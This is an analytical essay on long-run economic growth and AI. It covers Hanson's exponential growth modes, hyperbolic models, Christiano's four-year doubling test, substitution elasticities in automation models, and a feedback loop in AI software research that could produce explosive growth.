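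If output returned to the hyperbolic curve within ten years, the figures would at first look the same as those for a shift to a faster growth mode. In both cases growth would climb to a rate the world economy has never sustained. Later, growth would keep rising if output were on a hyperbola, but would settle at a new constant rate if the economy had entered a new growth mode.

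## Growth modes and the size of the next step

If the world economy enters a new growth mode, past modes are the only direct evidence of how fast it might grow. The standard estimate comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who concluded in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) that history "weakly suggests" a mode within the next century in which output doubles in days. His method is simple enough to check, though the forecast sounds absurd.

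### Two million years of output

Hanson's May 2000 revision of the paper uses 54 estimates of world output, measured by the number of people that output could support at subsistence. For the period before 10,000 BC, DeLong had relied on one author's 1960 speculations. Hanson replaced these with two newer estimates of about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and about half a million in 750,000 BC.

He first modelled output as a sum of exponentials. A new mode starts out tiny but grows faster than the old one, so it eventually makes up most of the total. Three exponentials fitted visibly worse than four.

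| Mode | Doubling time | Largest part of the total from | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 7.5 |
| (No clear interpretation) | 58 years | 1730 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | More than 6.3 |

The four exponentials had an average error of 1.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. This comparison is biased towards the modes because four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has about three. The modes should therefore fit better even if the hyperbola is closer to the truth. Hanson's hyperbola also had no random shocks, unlike Roodman's.

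The foraging mode is especially uncertain, because it depends on just three population figures. The geneticists whose work Hanson used said only that they couldn't reject exponential growth over this period. Even the date when growth began is unclear. If the population rose from 10,000 to 4 million after 200,000 BC, the doubling time was about 22,000 years, and growth was about 25 times faster under farming than under foraging, rather than 250 times.

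### Why industry arrived more smoothly

Hanson suspected that the 58-year mode wasn't real. A simple sum can only switch between modes at one speed, and the fit seemed to need an extra mode to make the Industrial Revolution gradual enough. He therefore tried a more flexible formula, which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and the power a determines how far one can replace the other. When a = 1, this is the simple sum. When a is above 1, the modes are substitutes and the switch is sharper. When a is between 0 and 1, they are complements, meaning each makes the other more useful, and the switch is more gradual.

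The economy's growth rate is then an average of the two modes' rates, with the new mode weighted by y^a / (x^a + y^a). If y is one hundredth the size of x and a = 2.4, Hanson's estimate for the arrival of farming, the new mode's weight is about 0.002 per cent, so it has almost no effect on growth. With a = 0.094, his estimate for industry, the weight is 39 per cent. A new mode that complements the old one therefore starts to raise growth while it is still tiny, and the old mode continues to hold growth back long after the new one has overtaken it.

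With this formula, three modes fitted slightly better than four had before, with the same number of adjustable parameters.

| | Foraging | Farming | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 224,000 years | 909 years | 6.3 years |
| Overtakes the previous mode in | 2,000,000 BC | 4856 BC | 2020 |
| Doublings of output | 8.9 | 7.6 | More than 9.2 |
| Speed relative to the previous mode | About 150 times | About 250 times | About 140 times |
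| Power a | Unknown | 2.4 | 0.094 |
| Length of the transition | Unknown | 2,400 years | 430 years |

(The last row follows from the formula. It gives the time in which the growth rate goes from 10 to 90 per cent of the way between the old rate and the new one. Foraging's speed is relative to the growth of animal brains, which Hanson used as an earlier mode.)

The industrial transition took fewer years than the farming transition, but it was much smoother relative to the speed of the new growth mode. It lasted nearly 70 industrial doubling times, while the farming transition lasted fewer than three farming doubling times. If the growth modes simply added together, the switch to industry would have taken only about 40 years.

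Hanson's explanation is that farming and foraging competed for the same land and labour, so farming mostly replaced foraging. But industry and farming helped each other, because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology made farms more productive.

But the labels can't be taken literally. In this fit the industrial mode doesn't overtake the "farming" mode until 2020, so the "farming" mode must include much of the twentieth-century economy outside farming. Hanson suggested that the new mode might really be science, where knowledge spreads through networks of specialists. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, while world output in 1750 took around a century to double. He considered this weak evidence, and it is easier to single out journals now than it would have been in 1750. Some of the smoothness may also come from the way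 industry spread. Industry reached Britain and the Netherlands long before Japan, and a single formula for the whole world treats these separate transitions as one slow transition.

A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of nearly 12 per cent a year, which the world economy has never come close to. According to the formula, the world is halfway through the transition and growth should still be rising, from about 5 per cent in 2000 to 5.7 per cent in 2026. About 0.7 points of the 2026 figure come from DeLong's allowance for new kinds of goods, which multiplies income per head since 1800 by four. Without it, the figure is 5 per cent, still well above the International Monetary Fund's forecast of 3.1 per cent. So the recent slowdown is a problem for Hanson's preferred model as well as for the hyperbola. The four-exponential version fits better because its growth rate has already levelled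 off.

### Doubling in weeks

Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming that it will differ from industry roughly as past modes differed from their predecessors. If the next speed-up matches one of the three in the table, the doubling time falls from 6.3 years to 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The precision of the forecast depends on the fit. The four-exponential model gives possible doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. The two models fit history almost equally well, but their forecasts for the next doubling time range from nine days to four years.

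The dates are even less certain. In the CES model, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996 if industry had lasted for as many doublings as farming or foraging. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the date is 2072. Another way of counting the doublings gives 2067, 2075 and 2120. When Hanson refitted the model using only data up to 1900, he got nearly the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but the date when industry overtakes the old mode moved to about 2060, forty years later than with the full data. He concluded that the model estimates growth rates better than dates.

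In his illustration, the new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6 per cent (from 4 per cent to 4.2, say). By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between 2 million BC and 2040.

Hanson cautioned that faster modes may not be possible, because the economy may be approaching limits on its size or growth rate, and that modes may not differ in any regular way. In May 2000 he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, but he softened this to "could see" in the final version, which Karnofsky quotes in *A note on historical economic growth*. Karnofsky sees no strong reason for modes to follow a pattern, though he thinks the extrapolation is a reasonable best guess.

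The forecast has also varied over time. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) expected a doubling time of between one month and four years. Ten years later, his IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity* put past speed-ups at 60 to 250 times and the next doubling time at a week to a month. It also says that output currently doubles in about 15 years. Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives three months and three weeks, so a week to a month follows only from the 6.3-year doubling time, which the economy hasn't reached.

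Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* uses the same three eras to make a much milder forecast. It puts growth at below a hundredth of a per cent a year in the stone age, a fraction of a per cent in the agricultural age and several per cent in the industrial age. The next step would be sustained double-digit growth, with output doubling in years. We can't tell from history alone whether the next mode will be ten or a hundred times faster.

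Another argument for very fast growth doesn't rely on the historical pattern. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson points out that about two-thirds of income in rich countries is paid as wages, so a technology that replaced human labour could affect the whole economy, unlike one that improved a single industry. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* adds that factories can usually double the stock of physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. Today the extra machines would be of little use without more workers to run them. If machines could do nearly all the work, output would rise in proportion to capital, and the economy could double every month or so.

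This makes monthly doubling a little easier to understand. But it only applies once machines can replace almost all workers, and the estimate assumes that mines, power stations and building sites can expand as quickly as factories. If they can't, growth will be slower, however good the AI is.

### Is the next mode overdue?

IEEE Spectrum counts nine doublings of the economy in the foraging era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era, so Hanson suggests that the next transition may be overdue. But the industrial era's higher count could also mean that growth modes can last for more doublings than the first two did.

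A Bayesian estimate takes both possibilities into account. Suppose that a mode is equally likely to end during any doubling, but that nobody knows how likely. Start from a standard prior that says almost nothing about the answer, then add the evidence: foraging ended after 8.9 doublings, farming ended after 7.6, and industry has lasted at least 10. These add up to 26.5 doublings, and

chance that industry lasts another x doublings = (26.5 / (26.5 + x))²

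The power is 2 because two modes have ended. This formula gives the middle column of the table, which assumes that output continues to double every 20 years. The last column uses a Pareto prior, which allows for some extremely long modes.

| Time from now | Chance of a new mode | Chance if very long modes are possible |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 14% | 5% |
| 100 years | 29% | 10% |
| 200 years | 47% | 17% |

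With the first prior, the median wait for a new mode is 11 more doublings, or 220 years. With the second, it is about 176 doublings, which would multiply output by about 10^53. That is almost certainly physically impossible, so the first prior seems more sensible. But even the first prior gives a much lower chance of a new mode this century than "overdue" suggests.

These estimates use only the lengths of past modes. Raising the chance of a new mode within 40 years from 14 to 50 per cent would take evidence about six times as likely to appear if a new mode were that close as if it weren't. Recent progress in AI may or may not be evidence that strong, but a starting estimate based on two completed modes shouldn't be hard to overturn.

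Ordinary world growth today is weak evidence against a new growth mode. In Hanson's CES fit, the switch to farming took about 1 per cent of a foraging doubling time, and the switch to industry took 47 per cent of a farming one. If the next transition also takes less than half of the old doubling time, it might not be visible until less than ten years before it is largely complete, so normal growth in 2026 is a poor guide to the 2040s.

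The industrial case is less clear than this suggests. British output grew by about 0.6 per cent a year between 1476 and 1781, fast enough to double in little more than a century and several times faster than Hanson's farming mode. Either the farming era didn't have a constant growth rate, or Britain began to leave it well before factories, in which case alert observers could have had centuries of warning.

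### Past transitions and the four-year test

Christiano's four-year test can be generalized to whether output doubled over some period of 4n years before it first doubled in n years. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied this test to estimates of gross world product, most of them DeLong's, and found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having previously doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, apparently without an earlier doubling within 24,000 years.

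By this test, the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff. There was a near miss after 1300, when output doubled within 300 years. It hadn't doubled in the 1,200 years immediately before, but only because it shrank between 1100 and 1300. It had doubled in the 1,200 years up to 1200.

Both exceptions depend on the early population figures that Garfinkel distrusts, and they are sensitive to which dates have estimates, since so few do. AI Impacts described the earlier case as less clear, and added a note in May 2020 that its spreadsheet was temporarily wrong. The result for industry is more reliable because the modern figures are much better.

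The next transition could still fail the test. Suppose output is doubling every 15 years when a new mode arrives with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, and the transition is as smooth as the one to industry in Hanson's formula. Most of the rise in the growth rate then takes about three years. The economy fails the test because output grows by less than 50 per cent in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins. If the transition were as sharp as the one to farming, most of the rise would take about six weeks.

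An equally smooth transition would count as slow by Christiano's definition if output in the new mode took more than about a month to double. The milder forecasts, in which output takes a year or more to double, would easily qualify. The classification therefore depends on the size of the next step as well as its smoothness.

### A staircase around a hyperbola

Hanson summarises his results in round numbers: each mode multiplied output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Take 300 for "a few hundred". Output then rises 300-fold while the growth rate rises 100-fold. On a hyperbola, the growth rate is proportional to Y^B, so the same increase requires 300^B = 100, which gives

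B = log 100 / log 300 = 0.81

On a chart of growth against output, Hanson's modes form a staircase, and a hyperbola with a B of about 0.8 runs through the middle of it. Growth on the staircase is up to ten times faster than on the hyperbola just after a step and up to ten times slower just before the next one. This gap is large, but AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that historical growth rates range over five orders of magnitude. Its reading of DeLong's data implies a B between 0.5 and 0.75, a little below the 0.8 for Hanson's modes and close to Roodman's 0.55.

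The stepwise model, like the hyperbola, leads to a singularity if its steps never end. A 300-fold increase takes 8.2 doublings, so a mode that doubles every 15 years lasts about 123 years. The next mode doubles every 55 days and lasts 15 months, and the one after that doubles every 13 hours and lasts four and a half days. All the later modes together last about an hour, so infinitely many modes fit into about 125 years. Roodman made this point in his reply to Garfinkel's review, writing that after a mode that doubled in days or weeks, another revolution could come within days and bring a doubling time of seconds.

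Hanson thought growth would probably reach physical limits within a few decades of the next transition, so he didn't expect an infinite series of modes. Even a slow new mode, with a doubling time of two years, would last only 40 years if it went through 20 doublings, which is more doublings than any mode so far has had.

The two readings therefore agree about the long run, but they can disagree sharply about the next few decades. On a hyperbola, the current growth rate determines the time left before the singularity. If B is 0.81, an economy that doubles every 15 years has 27 years left. On the staircase, the time left in the current mode also depends on how far that mode has run. An economy growing at the same rate could have 125 years left if the mode has just begun, or 15 months if it is about to end.

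### What two transitions can support

The world economy has changed modes at most twice since people began foraging. Hanson gets a third speed-up by including the growth of animal brains, but he concedes that this isn't directly comparable, because brain size isn't a measure of output.

Two cases are enough to show that a long period of steady growth can end in much faster growth, but they are much weaker evidence of how much faster it will be. If the speed-ups in the CES fit, about 250 and 140 times, are random draws from a single bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 90 per cent range for the next one runs from about 10 to 3,500 times, or a doubling time between seven months and 16 hours. With the figures of 250 and 60 from IEEE Spectrum, the range is so wide that it includes a next mode slower than the present one. Hanson's estimate of about two weeks looks precise only because a few numbers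 from one fit happen to be close together.

Even the number of transitions is open to doubt, because a formula with eight adjustable parameters could probably fit neat growth modes to some of Roodman's simulated hyperbolas. A fairer comparison would be to fit both models to the data up to each of several dates and score their forecasts for the following century. But the result would depend heavily on the early population figures and on one well-measured transition.

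## How a small, fast AI sector changes total growth

In Hanson's simplest model, a new growth mode starts tiny and adds its output to that of the old one. The growth rate of total output is then the average of the growth rates of its parts, each weighted by its share of output at the start of the year. A sector that triples in a year (growth of 200 per cent) adds 2 percentage points to total growth if its share is 1 per cent, and 40 if its share is 20 per cent.

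Suppose AI produces 1 per cent of world output and everything else grows by 3 per cent a year. The table shows what happens if AI output doubles or triples every year.

| Year | AI's share at start (tripling) | Total growth (tripling) | AI's share at start (doubling) | Total growth (doubling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 1% | 4% |
| 2 | 3% | 9% | 2% | 5% |
| 3 | 8% | 19% | 4% | 7% |
| 4 | 20% | 42% | 7% | 10% |
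| 5 | 42% | 86% | 13% | 15% |
| 6 | 68% | 137% | 22% | 24% |
| 7 | 86% | 173% | 35% | 37% |

Total growth rises in these examples only because the faster-growing part of the economy makes up a growing share of the whole. Neither part accelerates. If AI output triples every year, total growth goes from 10 to 30 per cent in about a year and a half, and if it doubles every year, in a little over two and a half years. This is much quicker than on the hyperbolas, where the same rise took about 7 years with B = 1 and about 12 years with B = 0.55.

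AI's starting share affects only the timing. If that share were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the economy with the tripling AI sector would go through almost the same growth rates about two years later.

The assumption that AI keeps growing at the same rate is doubtful. A sector with 1 per cent of output can triple by drawing money, workers and electricity from the other 99 per cent. Once it makes up 42 per cent of the economy, it has much less to draw on and must itself produce most of what it needs to triple again. The later rows of the table therefore need more justification than the earlier ones.

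### The threefold threshold

Christiano's four-year test requires the four-year doubling to come before the one-year doubling. In an online discussion of the test, one critic argued that AI could develop gradually and still fail it. If AI starts small and grows faster than everything else, it might have no major effect on the economy until shortly before transforming it. The takeoff would then look sudden in GDP even though the technology had developed slowly.

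Christiano replied with the simplest possible model, in which AI output adds to human output. Suppose human output is fixed at 100 and AI output triples every year. When AI output reaches 100, the total is 200. A year later AI output is 300 and the total is 400, which is the first one-year doubling. Four years before AI output reached 100, it was about 1 and the total was about 101. The total therefore almost doubled in the four years before the one-year doubling began, and a little growth in human output would complete that doubling and pass the test.

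More generally, if AI output multiplies by m each year and human output is constant, the first one-year doubling begins when

AI output = human output / (m − 2)

If m is below 3, AI output has to overtake human output before total output can double in a year, and by then the total has usually doubled once. If m is above 3, the one-year doubling begins while AI output is still smaller than human output, so the four-year doubling hasn't happened yet. The next table allows for 3 per cent growth in human output.

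| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output when the one-year doubling begins, relative to human output | Rise in total output over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 194% | 213% |
| 3 | 97% | 119% |
| 4 | 49% | 67% |
| 10 | 12% | 26% |

With human output growing at this rate, the threshold is about 3.2, so an economy in which AI output triples every year passes narrowly. If AI output only doubles each year, total output never doubles within a year, because slower-growing human output always keeps the average growth rate below 100 per cent.

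When Christiano proposed the test, he gave a 30 per cent chance that the economy would fail it, and he later raised this to 40 to 50 per cent. He thought AI output was already growing more than threefold a year, though he put its revenue only in the billions. The revision was a modest change in his view, because he put almost all of this probability on scenarios that only narrowly fail. For example, an economy in which AI output quadruples each year fails the test, but it grows by two-thirds in the four years before its first one-year doubling. He gave much more sudden scenarios a less than 10 per cent chance.

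Christiano thought the biggest question was how much revenue AI would earn before it became transformative. If it reached tens of trillions of dollars a year, he thought a slow takeoff would be very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the result would depend on how people valued speculative investments in AI, and on how they valued AI's work on AI research compared with other intellectual work. Output could therefore pass the test on one measure and fail on another. Christiano could easily picture AI raising GDP long before it became superintelligent, which the critic had found hard to imagine. He thought the possible uses of AI added up to trillions of dollars, and that another five or ten years of growth at current rates could bring revenue to that level.

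### Why cheap output loses its weight

The additive model treats AI and people as perfect substitutes, but much of today's AI is more useful when people direct it, check it and do the parts it can't. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, unlimited AI could produce unlimited output even with a fixed amount of human work. If σ is below 1, AI and human work are complements, and the scarcer one limits total output. Hanson similarly explained the gradual arrival of industry by arguing that it complemented farming.

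If σ is 0.5 in the first example, where AI starts at 1 per cent of output and triples every year, total growth in the first five years is 3.7, 3.2, 3.1, 3.0 and 3.0 per cent, instead of 5, 9, 19, 42 and 86. AI output still triples every year, but its share of the economy falls from 1 per cent to about 0.35 per cent after one year and 0.12 per cent after two.

AI's share of spending shrinks because its price falls so sharply. With σ = 0.5, tripling AI output relative to everything else cuts its relative price to about a ninth, so people get three times as much AI and spend a third as much on it. Growth statistics weight each product by its share of spending, so AI counts for less every year as it outgrows the rest of the economy. In this example, AI can never raise total output by more than about 1 per cent, its original share.

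This is a problem for using the four-year test to measure how strange the world has become. Suppose people spend $100 on a fixed basket of goods, and AI lowers the price of the goods that account for half of that spending. If those goods become 10 times cheaper, the basket costs $55. If they become 10,000 times cheaper, it costs just over $50. The second change is a far larger technological advance, but it looks only slightly bigger in the statistics.

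Computers are the usual precedent. In a talk based on his work on AI and growth, Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, showed that information technology has remained at a few per cent of American output since 1985, although a phone now holds about 100 million times as many transistors as a computer of the early 1970s. The AI industry may be following the same pattern, as its prices have been falling almost as fast as its quality-adjusted output has risen, according to Korinek and McKelvey, in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*

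Quality-adjusted AI output can therefore grow far more than threefold a year without failing the four-year test, because the threshold applies to AI work valued at the price of the human work it replaces. If an AI system answers a thousand times as many questions but the extra answers are worth little, the value of its output rises by much less than a thousandfold.

### What unlimited automation is worth

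Economists call tasks that limit the whole "weak links". Kremer, whose population model appeared in 1993, published another paper that year about production processes in which one failure can ruin everything, named after the rubber O-ring that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use this idea to ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some of the economy's tasks while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of output, total output multiplies by

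(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American output, so with σ = 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country about 2 per cent richer. If AI instead took over half of all paid work, which is worth about a third of output, total output would rise by 19 per cent with σ = 0.3, their preferred value (their draft has 18). Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article on AI, cites the same 19 per cent as a reason to expect only modest effects on growth for a decade or two.

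But the calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, allow people and equipment to move to the tasks that machines can't do. If a fraction f of tasks remains, output multiplies by

(1 / f)^(1 / (1 − σ))

The next table compares the two formulas.

| σ | Free software (2% of output) | Half of paid work automated, workers idle | Half of paid work automated, workers move |
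|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 406% |

The last column is optimistic, since it assumes that an accountant can become an electrician or a nurse at no cost, and that every input is equally useful in every job. But it shows that the 19 per cent depends on more than weak links. Even the largest figure in the table would add only about 8 percentage points a year if it took 20 years to reach, which is too little for explosive growth.

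The gains are much larger when few tasks are left for people. With σ = 0.5 and a tenth of tasks left, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives a 100-fold increase in output. Growth would average more than 30 per cent a year if this took less than about 17 years. With σ at one third and a quarter of tasks left, output increases eightfold, which would have to happen within eight years to match that growth rate. They consider this combination unfavourable, but accept that it could plausibly prevent explosive growth.

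They also caution that assuming infinite productivity exaggerates the gains when machines do nearly everything. AI needs chips, and they estimated in 2023 that the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. If AI added nine times the existing input to each task, full automation would raise output only tenfold.

How a small, fast AI sector changes total growth depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the tasks AI can do and the ones it can't. Nobody has measured this elasticity, and it could change as AI improves. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87, but these describe how easily capital in general replaces labour in general. *GATE* (2025), which presents a model of AI automation, treats the elasticity between tasks as constant but acknowledges that the real pattern is probably much more complex.

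### The last tasks

Most of the benefit of automation comes from extending it to more tasks, so the small gains from automating a third of the economy do not imply small gains from automating all of it. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new kinds of task after 1950, they would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023, even with much better machines for the tasks already automated. To make this estimate, they asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, which they call a "heroic measurement".

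Suppose, then, that AI takes over the same number of percentage points of tasks every year, does them at almost no cost, and frees people to work on what remains. With σ = 0.5, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula implies that

growth from automation = 2 / (years until every task is automated)

This is 2 per cent a year with a century to go, 10 per cent with 20 years to go, and 30 per cent with less than seven. The path is exactly a hyperbola with a growth exponent B of 0.5, and for other values of σ, B is 1 − σ. Steady automation in an economy with weak links can therefore produce hyperbolic growth even if extra output never leads to extra ideas, because each task that machines take over frees people for the tasks still holding the economy back. Since B is never above 1, output would easily pass the four-year test.

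Jones and Tonetti add feedback from output to ideas and further automation. When they assume that machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would have been without any acceleration. When they assume that all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth is close to 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite by about 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. These figures are preliminary, and in a talk about a month later Jones gave a growth rate of 13 per cent by 2040 for the faster case.

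The faster case can be simplified to the hyperbolic equation with B = 1.06. Starting from a growth rate of 4.2 per cent, this simplified version reaches the singularity in 1 / (1.06 × 0.042), or about 23 years. The full model takes around 40 years. So even when every machine improves like a computer, weak links leave decades between the first rise in growth and the explosion.

Growth in the slower case eventually rises well above its rate in the first 50 years. Jones and Tonetti calculate that it approaches 19 per cent a year, though extremely slowly. That figure is very sensitive to a measure of the strength of the feedback, which is 0.95 in their calibration, close to the level of 1 at which growth would explode. At 0.90, the same formula gives 9 per cent, and at 0.99 it gives 99 per cent. An economy that automates everything and one that never automates the last 3 per cent of tasks also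 follow indistinguishable paths for the next 75 years, so decades of slow growth wouldn't show which kind of economy people were in.

The two sides therefore agree on more than their forecasts suggest. Jones thinks that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, while Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the last tasks to be automated are the most valuable, because automating them removes the final bottlenecks. They disagree about how soon machines will take over these last tasks, and whether they ever will. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that may need people for at least several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia during a confused night or rewiring an old building. Erdil and Besiroglu think that about 30 or 40 years is the longest plausible gap between AI's first noticeable effect on the economy and full automation.

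Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the Jones and Tonetti model contains little specific to AI. New ideas in the model improve machines in general, but real companies have a strong incentive to aim their research at whatever is holding them back. The model also has no category for digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment while the human workforce grows slowly. Coey doesn't build an alternative model, so it remains unclear how much these changes would speed up growth.

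Erdil and Besiroglu make a rough estimate of how fast an economy could grow if AI could replace people at every task. They estimate that at 2023 prices, enough computing power to match a human brain would cost about $15,000 per digital worker, and that an economy investing 20 per cent of its output could then grow by more than 30 per cent a year without any new technology. The estimate leaves out the cost of robots and depends on a very uncertain figure for the brain's computing power. If the true figure is ten times higher, growth that fast looks unlikely at those prices.

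Full automation can remove the human bottleneck, but complementarity between tasks makes the transition smooth only if AI takes over the remaining tasks gradually. Suppose that σ is 0.5, and that over 20 years AI takes over half of all tasks, raising output fourfold. If a new generation of AI systems and robots then takes over the other half within two years, output will double in a year after growing by about 43 per cent in the previous four. The economy will fail the four-year test because the tasks that held back growth for two decades will have been automated almost simultaneously.

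## The AI research loop as a faster hyperbola

An AI sector that triples every year grows at a fixed rate. But AI can also do research, including research on AI, and then the better it gets, the faster it improves. This feedback produces a hyperbola, and it could run much faster than the old feedback between population and ideas.

### Labour that output can buy

Davidson's case for explosive growth depends on which inputs are accumulable, meaning that they increase when output does. For most of history, labour, capital and technology were all accumulable. Doubling labour and capital doubles output, and doubling technology as well raises it further, which economists call increasing returns. Growth then accelerates unless new ideas very quickly become harder to find.

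Davidson argues that capital and technology alone didn't produce increasing returns once birth rates fell and more output no longer led to more workers. AI labour would restore increasing returns.

His argument rests on growth models as well as ancient history. Most of the models economists built to explain steady modern growth also predict explosive growth if machines can substitute well enough for people. Among the objections, he lists that no part of the economy was growing explosively when he wrote. He also cites a survey in which every expert thought it 90 per cent likely that income per head would grow by less than 5 per cent a year on average until 2100. He discounts the survey somewhat because it gave the experts growth figures for the twentieth century but no information about AI. He still finds both explosive growth and stagnation plausible this century.

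Davidson's feedback runs through the whole economy, which has to build chip factories and power stations before it can run more AI systems. In a shorter loop, better software lets the same chips do more research, and that research produces better software. This is the fastest form of the AI research loop, because a company can put an improved system to work on research almost immediately. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that the loop could compress years of AI progress into months. The paper's 22 authors include Davidson, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

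### The idea production function

Economists use an idea production function to describe how research effort turns into progress. For AI software it is

improvement in A per month = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality and E is effective research labour, which counts both people and AI systems, adjusted for skill and speed. The exponent λ gives the return to extra researchers. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If λ is lower, progress less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β = 0, a fixed research team improves software by the same percentage every month. If β = 1, it adds the same absolute amount every month, which is a shrinking percentage.

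Suppose that AI does all AI research. Doubling software quality then doubles the amount of research that the existing chips can do, so E is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

where c is a constant. This is the hyperbolic equation with software quality in place of output and λ − β in place of B. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if their ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

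Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, averaged over three fields of AI research. These values give a net exponent of 0.39 and an r of about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality makes ideas harder to find, so maintaining the same percentage growth takes 65 per cent more research labour. But the doubling also supplies 100 per cent more labour, so growth accelerates.

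"Software quality" combines two things that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. The equation fits efficiency best, because halving the computing power a system needs allows twice as many copies to run. A gain in capability is much harder to convert into a number of extra researchers.

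### A clock that runs in months

On a hyperbola, the time left is 1/(B × g), where g is the current growth rate. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months, or 15.4 per cent growth a month. With B at 0.39, the time left is 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or about 17 months.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, get the same result from these values. They also point out that growth is already accelerating during the first doubling, which therefore takes less than 4.5 months. If the first doubling has to take the full 4.5 months, the singularity is 19 months away. Chan and colleagues also give a figure of 17 months, but for the time until progress is ten times as fast as today. They don't expect infinite progress, and treat the singularity as the point where the model breaks down.

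Starting from growth of 3 per cent a year, and with Roodman's exponent of 0.55, the world economy would take 61 years to reach its singularity. The AI research loop has a lower exponent, so its growth rate rises less as it grows. It is faster only because software quality starts out growing about 60 times as fast as world output. If software started out improving by 3 per cent a year, the loop would take 85 years.

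The next table follows the loop and adds a deliberately extreme assumption about the economy. AI work starts at 0.1 per cent of the value of human work, and its value rises in proportion to software quality. This assumes that AI can replace people at anything, that firms use every improvement immediately, and that extra AI work never loses value.

| Months since AI took over all AI research | Speed of software progress | Software quality | AI work relative to human work |
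|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 0.3% |
| 12 | 3.6 | 26 | 2.6% |
| 15 | 10 | 375 | 38% |
| 16 | 26 | 4,100 | 410% |

If human output grows by 3 per cent a year, total output rises by less than 6 per cent in the first twelve months and then almost fivefold in the next four months. The economy fails Christiano's four-year test badly, even though software quality follows one smooth equation. A smooth process can therefore have a sudden effect on output when it starts small and moves much faster than the rest of the economy.

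The timeline in the table starts only when AI does all AI research, which hasn't happened yet. Whether progress would then follow that timeline depends on the exponent, computing power and how quickly each round of improvement can follow the last.

### Uncertainty about the exponent

The time left is very sensitive to r, the ratio of the return to research labour to the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The following dates are all for β = 1.01 and the same initial growth rate.

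| r | Time to the singularity |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | Never |
| 1.1 | 64 months |
| 1.2 | 32 months |
| 1.39 | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 7 months |

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three fields run from 1.2 to 1.9. Their 90 per cent ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so in two of the three fields the data can't rule out a loop that slows down. They also had to use rough proxies, such as counting the people who had published papers in a field to measure its research labour.

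The estimate of 1.40 for λ is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6. Growth economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, since researchers get in one another's way. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.39, the net exponent falls to 0.28 and the singularity moves from 17 to 23 months away. The delay is modest, so the ratio r matters more than either exponent separately.

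Chan and colleagues name errors that could make the estimates of r too low or too high. The estimates mostly leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools, and including them would raise r. However, computing power grew rapidly alongside the research workforce, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from extra chips. If the extra chips account for more than 28 per cent of the measured λ, and β is unchanged, λ falls below β and the acceleration disappears.

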